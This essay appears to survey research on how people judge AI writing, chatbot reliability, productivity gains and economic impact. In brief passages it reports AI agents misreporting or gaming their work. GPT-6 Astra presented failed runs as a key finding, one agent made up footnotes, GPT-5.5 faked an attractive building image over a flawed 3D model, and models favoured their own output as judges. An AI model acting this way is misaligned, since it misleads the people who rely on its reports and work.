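The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared pairs of unlabelled passages, one by a person and one by AI. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

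| How the AI passage was made | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompting | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for fine-tuning directly, and those for prompting follow from their odds ratios. These ratios can make the preferences look stronger than they were. The trained writers' odds ratio for the style of fine-tuned passages is 8.16, but they chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human one. The odds ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing AI (2.9 to 1) by the odds of choosing the human passage (1 to 2.9), which squares the 2.9.

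Trained writers rejected AI prose produced by ordinary prompting almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred it to the trained writers' own work. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its prose. Fine-tuning also made the AI passages harder for Pangram to detect, partly because it removed many of the clichés that had put the trained writers off. Pangram, the detector used for the estimates of AI text on Amazon, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

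Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the trained writers would earn $25,000 for a novel of that length. But the $81 buys only raw text, which somebody would still have to shape into a book.

The test used excerpts rather than whole books. The human writers were also imitating someone else for $75 a passage, so the results don't show that AI beats their own best work or writes as well as Atwood. Only 30 passages came from fine-tuned models, one per author, and general readers hardly agreed on which passages were better. Still, their mild preference for prompted AI text also appeared in a larger sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

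A 450-word passage can't show whether a model can sustain a plot. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that good novels need events that surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Jane Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. A model that writes a novel in one pass has to plant such clues before it has written the scene they prepare for. Elkins adds that the same model writes very different novels depending on how people prompt it and organise the work, so a bad AI novel may be due to the method as much as the model.

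### Who can tell?

Most people are poor at recognising AI writing. In earlier experiments, people told AI text from human text with only 50–52% accuracy, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed non-experts poems by famous poets mixed with imitations by GPT-3.5. Of their 16,340 guesses, 46.6% were right. The five poems they were least likely to think human were all by real poets, Nature Asia reports.

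Readers scored slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss. With so many guesses, that gap is very unlikely to be chance, so readers had noticed a real difference between the poems but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems more direct and easier to understand, and that they took the poems they liked to be human because they expected to prefer human poetry.

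In a second experiment, people who did not know who wrote the poems also rated the AI poems more highly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). He may be right, since readers can enjoy a banal poem, but the experiment measured what non-experts like.

People who often write with AI are much better at spotting it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as *National Geographic*, and AI wrote the other half to the same headlines. The four judges who rarely or never used AI for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were almost guessing. The five who often used AI for writing identified 93% of the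 AI articles and mislabeled only about 3% of the human ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

The four inexperienced judges didn't know how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced judges. They treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought people write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. The experienced judges knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while AI tends to use variations such as "notes" and "explains".

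These results are compatible with the poetry experiment because the readers and the texts were different. Someone who edits AI drafts every day has seen the same patterns thousands of times, unlike most readers of poetry. An article that AI writes to a headline is also mostly in the model's default style, whereas a short poem imitating T. S. Eliot leaves less room for that style to show.

Five people are a very small group, and Russell and colleagues chose them partly for their skill. They found one excellent judge, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. One of the five, who treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, caught at least 87% of the articles by older models but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro. None of the five judged fine-tuned prose of the kind that Pangram failed to detect, so we don't know whether they could recognise it.

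### The same text under different labels

Attribution bias means judging the same work differently depending on whether it is credited to a person or to AI. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested for it with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two versions better fitted a style such as science fiction or Cockney. The table shows how often they chose the AI version.

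| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among the models. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a bias against AI from human writing and from the human ratings that companies use in training. Whatever its cause, hiding who wrote a text would prevent this labeling effect when a chatbot judges AI writing.

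The models' explanations also changed with the labels. One model praised the human Cockney version for its commitment to the accent when it was correctly labeled, while another called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. In a larger test with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in about a third of 5,846 comparisons.

The human label named Queneau, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found a similar bias, but only in AI models. Labels may also matter less to people when they can check the work. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose this version when they thought a person had written it, compared with 12 of the 31 who saw the true label.

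The largest set of experiments found a smaller but consistent bias. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped with it, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. An early version of the research, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported no meaningful effect. Attitudes may have changed since, but a smaller study could also easily miss a 6% drop.

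In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude. Those who thought a person had written the story rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average, and those who knew AI had written it rated it 4.52. The difference of about 4% could easily be due to chance. Readers who saw no author's name gave the lowest average rating, 4.37, which is hard to explain as a penalty for the AI label.

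The label had a much clearer effect on how long people thought the story took to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes for a human author and 6 minutes for AI. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, whichever label they saw.

### How a low opinion survives a good story

A reader who enjoys an unlabelled AI story will usually assume a person wrote it, but a label may not improve her opinion of AI either. Suppose she believes AI can't write a moving story, and it then writes one she would love if she didn't know its source. If she sees an AI label first, she may assume the story took only minutes to write, read it less generously, and find it a little flat, as she expected.

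The teacher might also learn that AI wrote the story only after finishing it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 261 people in Japan. They read texts such as apologies, diary entries and passages from novels, and rated the supposed author. They rated the author again after learning that AI had generated or edited part of the text. The second time, they generally found the author less competent, caring, likeable and trustworthy, especially after personal messages. The teacher could likewise change her opinion of the story without changing her opinion of AI.

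An average penalty of 6% is too small to make a reader hate a story she would otherwise have loved, but the effect varies between readers. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labeled as AI-written than one labeled as human-written, while people with a high opinion of AI recommended both about equally. Nakano and colleagues likewise found a smaller drop among people who knew more about AI. The label therefore seems to matter most to people who dislike AI or know little about it, whose minds a good story might otherwise have changed.

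None of these experiments asked people afterwards what they thought AI could do, so we can't be sure that the label keeps people's opinion of AI low. Some readers would also have sensible reasons not to raise their opinion. The teacher, for example, could fairly suspect that someone had picked the best of fifty attempts or rewritten half of the text.

### What remains when the style is gone

Favourite words and clichés may soon be less help in spotting AI writing, because companies can train models to avoid them. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether AI stories differ from human ones in what happens and how the story unfolds. They used a model to derive a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five AI models. The resulting set has 61,608 stories averaging almost 5,000 words, about ten times the length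 of the passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test.

An AI model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the main character's choices determine the ending. The researchers dropped the 47 questions about style and trained a simple program to use the other 257 answers to identify human stories. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to human and AI stories. A program that labeled every story AI would be right five times out of six but would score only about 45.

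| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The main character's choices settle the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Emotions appear mainly as physical sensations | 81% | 38% |
| The main character is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

A human mystery might open at the funeral and work backwards through several decades, while AI would start with the first clue and end with the solution. Human stories also contained more revelations that make readers reinterpret earlier scenes, which is the skill Elkins thinks AI lacks. Removing clichés and overwritten passages from 278 of the AI stories hardly helped them pass as human, as the program's score fell from 95.5 to 93.9.

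The comparison somewhat favours the human authors, because an editor had chosen their stories for publication, while the AI stories were unselected, unrevised responses to a prompt. The typical AI choices aren't necessarily faults either, since plenty of good stories have one plot and a clear moral. The larger problem is how often the models make the same choices. Of the six stories written from each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

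A reader could therefore enjoy one AI story and be bored by the twentieth, and a test with short excerpts wouldn't show this. Russell and colleagues didn't ask people to sort the stories, so we don't know how many of these patterns an ordinary reader would notice.

### Which AI writing people notice

Readers who notice AI writing mainly when it is bad judge AI by a biased sample, a problem statisticians call a selection effect. For example, someone might read 100 AI stories, half of them good, and recognise 40 of the bad ones as AI but only 5 of the good ones. Only 11% of the stories she attributes to AI would then be good. If she also blamed AI for ten bad stories that people wrote, the figure would fall to 9%. She might reasonably conclude that AI hardly ever writes well.

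Those numbers are invented, but there is evidence for parts of the process. People seldom suspect AI unless something prompts them to. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared passages about moral questions, half of them written by AI. When asked who had written the passages, only seven people (2.5%) guessed that AI had written any, and most thought undergraduates had written them all. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed AI-written personal messages to more than 1,300 Americans and found that most people don't realise when AI has written one. Those who knew AI had written a message called the sender lazy and insincere.

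The poetry experiment is the best evidence that people mistake good AI writing for human writing, at least if "good" means what non-experts like. One group of readers rated the AI poems higher than the human poems, and another group was more likely to think a human had written a poem when it was by AI than when it was by a person. Because these were separate groups, the experiment doesn't show that individual readers thought the poems they liked best were written by humans.

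Some book reviewers also blame AI for writing they dislike. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the independent researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In only 4.4% of the reviews did the reviewer suspect that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that means 13 of 37 reviews, all about three books. No other category exceeded 6%.

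Some reviewers had good evidence, such as gardening book authors who didn't seem to exist and pictures that looked AI-generated. Others used "AI" to mean "bad". Of the 36 reviews that clearly accused a book of using AI, seven gave no evidence, and two were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some took bad grammar as a sign of AI, the same mistake the inexperienced judges had made with articles.

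Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Among reviewers who strongly complained that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text, but their readers may also be quicker to blame AI because they already have it in mind.

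These reviews can't show whether satisfied readers recognise AI writing. Dibia looked for suspicion only in reviews with three stars or fewer, so a reader who knew AI had written a book and still gave it five stars wouldn't appear in his figures. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, the book reviewers most often accused of being AI-written, averages 4.1 stars, even though half of its prominent critical reviews make that accusation. Readers who rated it highly may not have suspected AI or may not have minded.

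Some evidence also counts against a simple link between quality and detection. General readers preferred the prompted passages to human ones, even though Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted passages. These readers missed or ignored the recognisable signs of AI writing. Trained writers' preferences fit the link better, because they disliked the passages that Pangram detected most easily and preferred the fine-tuned ones that it missed.

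The selection effect should be weakest among people who write with AI every day. The experienced judges caught 93% of the AI articles, so they can't have been noticing only the worst ones. If such people say that most AI writing is dull, a biased sample is unlikely to explain their opinion, at least for short nonfiction in a model's default style. People who seldom use AI are more likely to be misled, because they miss far more AI writing and are almost as confident in their guesses.

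Labelling every AI-written text would make attribution bias more common, but it would also remove the selection effect, so it would probably still give people a more accurate idea of how well AI writes. A reader who marks every AI story down by 6% can still see that half of them are good, but a reader who recognises only the bad ones doesn't know that AI wrote the others.

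## Where do people overestimate AI?

People can overestimate AI when it answers factual questions, because a wrong answer often reads exactly like a right one. This can happen even to people who underestimate AI because they notice its writing only when it is bad.

### Trust in a single answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell when a chatbot is right. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

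Researchers can extract the probability a language model assigns to its own answer, but chatbot users normally see only the words. The calibration gap is the difference between that probability and people's confidence in the same answer. To see whether the model's probability or people's confidence was more accurate, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

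Suppose people are 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 20 are right. They are off by 30 points on the first group and 0 on the second, so their weighted average error is 18 points. In the experiment, this error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

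| Model | Answers that were right | Using the model's probabilities | Using people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 78% | 59% |

Longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at judging them. In a second experiment, some participants saw answers with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted the answers with long explanations most and those with only a phrase least. But they picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only a phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

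When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they followed the model 82% of the time. That was reasonable, because on the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. But they couldn't tell which answers they needed to look up.

The size of the overestimate is less certain. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50–63% right. Someone who had found chatbots right nine times out of ten would have looked overconfident on these questions, even if she was correct about chatbots in general. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, people's average estimate was almost exactly right. Together, these results are stronger evidence that people can't tell which answers are wrong than that they overestimate how many are right.

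Some of this overconfidence may come from reading any supporting text, whether or not an AI wrote it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked whether claims were true, and their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. They were more confident after reading retrieved passages than after reading a model's explanation alone.

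Steyvers and colleagues estimated that people would better judge the accuracy of a model's answers if those answers included "I am not sure" whenever the model gave them a low probability. They based this estimate on a selection of responses they had already collected, and the participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

### Who is most willing to rely on AI?

People who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, as Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They attribute this to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a model produces a poem is more likely to find AI magical, and people who do are keener to use it. The link was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

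This doesn't mean that less knowledgeable people think AI is more capable. Tully and colleagues found that beliefs about capability did not explain the link. A person can be unsure what AI can do and still find it amazing and let it write her wedding speech. Using AI often doesn't necessarily make people knowledgeable either. When Searchlight asked how a chatbot produces its replies, regular users did no better than others.

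Critics often blame overestimation on language that describes AI as if it were human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans. Some read articles about how models "think" and make decisions, while others read the same articles with the human-like wording removed. The wording made little or no difference to their views on whether AI would escape human control, replace workers or benefit society. A separate group who read warnings about AI's dangers did change their views, so the experiment could detect a change.

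Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether people would trust an AI's answers, and their participants read the articles in a single sitting. A product that acts human, like the friendly AI Morgan in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, may also mislead people more than an article that describes AI in human terms.

### How much time AI saves

People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them with their own work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

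Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

A programmer who has just finished a task with AI can't know how long the task would have taken without it. She may remember typing very little and forget how long she spent reading and correcting the output. But the study included only 16 people, and they knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them than it might have offered a newcomer.

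The slowdown finding is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers a follow-up study published that February, newer models speed developers up. However, METR could no longer measure the effect reliably, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. If a programmer expects AI to halve the time for three of her ten tasks, and leaves those three out to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will measure only the tasks where AI helps least. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

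Someone who cites the 2025 trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is therefore probably underestimating today's models. But the trial is good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed. That is another reason to be cautious about the claim Anthropic employees made to METR in autumn 2026, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

AI can also save one person time by creating work for someone else. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. An employee who sends such work may believe that AI saved an hour. However, the survey relied on the recipients' own accounts, and as the book reviews showed, people sometimes blame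 AI for bad work that a person did.

### AI at its best and on an ordinary day

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had built an operating system. One engineer gave the model the task and an empty folder, and it coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and network, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

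In the same month, Fable 5.2 failed to meet the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

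The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round of the test, counts a score of 65% as a failure because somebody still has to find and fix every mistake, and some mistakes are hard to spot. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

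The result slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered lowers its score. Scores are also rising quickly. In October the best models, including Fable 5.1, scored 65%, and a month later Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

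AI can struggle with ordinary tasks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes a first attempt, in February, to have AI copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter site Substack. Copying an article to both usually takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste. Another transferred the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes, and at one point hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

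Other tests of real work give very different success rates, partly because they set different standards:

- Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that asked whether a manager would accept AI's work without editing it.
- PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covers a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, built from professionals' actual assignments.
- The Remote Labor Index uses 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. People compare the AI's work with a professional's, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.
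- IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives results for questions about real spreadsheets and reports.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, late 2025 | Usable without edits (7 out of 9) | About 65% of tasks |
| MIT, late 2025 | Superior quality (9 out of 9) | Never more than 50% |
| Berkeley, July 2026 | Completing the assignment | About 25% |
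| Remote Labor Index, mid-2026 | At least as good as the professional's work | 16.1% (Fable 5) |
| Spreadsheet questions, November 2026 | Right on all five attempts | 62.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The tasks also differ, so the table can't show whether AI is improving. The Remote Labor Index reuses the same projects, so its results can be compared over time. The best agent completed 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% about eight months later. On 8 November 2026, a reader of Epoch AI's post was still quoting the 2.5% figure.

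Companies that use AI to check AI's work may badly overestimate its quality. When the Remote Labor Index tried replacing its human judges with an AI, the AI's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge had to open the 3D model in professional software to see the flaws, and current agents use such software poorly. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

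### Right once, or right every time?

Someone who tries a chatbot once or twice on an easy task will probably see it succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how consistent models are, using 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. One question shows mugs of coffee, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

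The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five succeeded at least once in every group. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The weakest model scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right at least once.

Even a low error rate adds up when a job needs many correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97^4), but 20 in a row only 54% (0.97^20). A shopkeeper who asks it to read one delivery note will think it nearly perfect. If she has it read 20 notes a day and never checks them, errors will enter her stock records on almost half of all days.

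The exam makes models look less reliable than they are on a typical easy question. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kind. They kept a question only if the failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who only exchange text with a chatbot will see fewer such mistakes.

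Simple mistakes may soon be a poor guide to where AI falls short. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, argues that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. Simple errors still happen, as the coffee mugs show, but if they become rare, people will have fewer reminders to check the rest of the work and will more easily miss mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's false finding.

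### Does a capable model change the economy quickly?

People who judge AI's abilities correctly can still overestimate how soon it will change their lives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they say that progress in AI itself, the development of useful products, and diffusion each move at their own speed.

A company may release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to find out where it fails, train staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to how factories adopted electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and needed decades to redesign their factories around the new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, as they do electricity and the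 internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Medicine in 2026 fits their argument well, since Microsoft was still preparing its first hospital trial more than a year after GPT-5 came out. The survey of executives that thisnick cites also fits, because most firms used AI but few had seen any change in productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between how many people use a technology and how much they use it for. Four years after its release, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but someone who asks it for a recipe every Sunday counts as one of them, even though she has hardly changed how she lives or works.

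Revenue is stronger evidence, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't value. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning revenue at a rate of $30.4 billion a year, almost five times as much as a year earlier. Few technologies have grown that fast. But even if all the customers had been American, their spending would have equaled only about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion the US economy produces each year. Revenue can therefore grow very fast for several years before most people notice much change at work.

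AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of its own models. These companies have reorganised their work around AI in a year or two. They are unusual because they build the technology, employ enthusiasts and mostly produce code. But their speed matters more than that of other companies their size, because faster AI research leads to better models for everyone else. Hospitals that are slow to adopt those models can delay their use without slowing their development.

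Another explanation for AI's limited economic effects so far, from Hong and colleagues, is that its work usually isn't good enough yet. An employee whose AI does 65% of what a task requires still has to check and repair the result. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over the task once AI can do 100% of it. By February 2026, AI had matched experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but its economic effects remained muted. Ho thinks this is because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work.

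The two explanations differ on how soon employers will use AI for a task once it can do it properly. Hong and colleagues' explanation implies that they should start soon afterwards, as Epoch AI did with its charts, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that it may take years, as seems likely with diagnosis. Both are probably right about different kinds of work. A small research group can change how it makes charts in an afternoon, and an error in a chart is much less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis.

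Predictions of sudden mass replacement have gone well beyond the evidence. Yiyou Sun, one of the creators of the Berkeley benchmark, said there were "predictions everywhere" that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to PYMNTS. In July 2026, agents completed about one in four of the benchmark's assignments. Newer models have come out since, but the predictions also cover hands-on jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

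Ho suggests that people make this mistake because they reduce a job to one task and assume that the job will disappear when AI can do the task. For example, his colleagues prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI learns to write better questions, the hard part will become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups, which nobody had listed as a separate task. Ho therefore expects AI to succeed at all three of his test tasks years before it could replace him.

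People can also overestimate one effect of AI while underestimating another. AI Digest's forecasters, for example, overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue.

### Opposite mistakes in the same person

A hospital manager who last tried a chatbot seriously in 2024 might underestimate AI's capability, thinking it can't diagnose a rare disease. The same manager might overestimate its reliability, pasting a free chatbot's long, confident answer about the rules on storing patient records into a memo without checking it. She might also overestimate how quickly AI will spread, promising her board that new transcription software will halve the doctors' paperwork by spring although the clinics haven't agreed on how to use it.

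Someone who expects too little of AI in one respect and too much in another might say "about the same" if a pollster asked whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person. Her answer would seem moderate and sensible because the question would not reveal either error. A poll of thousands of people can miss the same errors.

Correcting one of her mistakes wouldn't necessarily correct the others. Watching a good model work through a difficult case might convince her that AI can diagnose rare diseases, but it could also make her even less likely to check the next memo. To learn how often the chatbot is wrong, she would have to check a lot of its answers against the rules. She wouldn't learn from either experience how long her clinics will take to change the way they work.

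## What changes people's beliefs about AI capability?

To see whether people correct their mistakes about AI, researchers have to ask the same people more than once. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its experts, superforecasters and members of the public how much AI will matter by 2040, a question it had also asked them the summer before. They answered on a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table shows the average level each group expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

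| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the public's gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The superforecasters' most common view of AI changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

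About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average rises were small.

A forecaster who had already expected rapid progress in 2025 had no reason to change her answer when it came. But the public had expected less than the other groups, so the same nine months of progress should have surprised them more. Either they didn't notice it, or they didn't think it would matter much by 2040. The question is about AI's effects on society, so the answers don't show which explanation is right. Nobody can say before 2040 which group changed its answers by the right amount.

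### When AI gets good at your own job

Mathematicians had more reason than most people to notice what AI could do in 2026. OpenAI's models disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, and the company announced ten more advances in August and its Navier–Stokes solution in September. That month, three MIT researchers began asking graduate students and postdocs how they felt about AI in mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that 69.9% of the 266 people who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 9% said it had risen.

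That is a much bigger change than anything in LEAP, but the two can't be compared directly. LEAP checked people's answers against the ones they had given nine months earlier, whereas the mathematicians had to remember how they used to feel. The mathematicians also weren't a random sample. Brandenberger and colleagues asked friends at other universities to forward the survey to their departments, and it then spread by word of mouth and group chats. Students who are worried about AI are more likely to fill in a form about it. Brandenberger and colleagues call the result an informal temperature check. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

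The survey asked about careers, and mathematicians can have many reasons to leave besides a higher opinion of AI. According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, 76.3% of respondents thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and about as many felt less motivated to do research. Some feared that universities would use AI as an excuse to hire fewer people, and others didn't enjoy doing mathematics with it.

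The written answers give more detail about what people think AI can do. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, then watched AI find a much shorter, correct one, and has stopped doing such proofs alone. Another gets more done with AI but expects it to overtake them within about a year, even at choosing problems. A third tried it on a small lemma (a result used to prove a bigger one). It gave a faulty proof and claimed, without citations, that the result was well known, and the respondent called the exercise "a complete and utter waste of time and money".

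All three had tested AI on work they understood, but they reached very different opinions. They may well have used different models, which would explain much of the difference. Still, the third answer shows that trying AI in their own field doesn't always raise people's opinion of it.

Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results, so the figures may already be out of date. They may also exaggerate how quickly the mood changed. In July, many of the more than 20 mathematicians a reporter spoke to at a congress in Philadelphia were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. But the two groups were different people, and the Philadelphia group included prominent professors with secure jobs.

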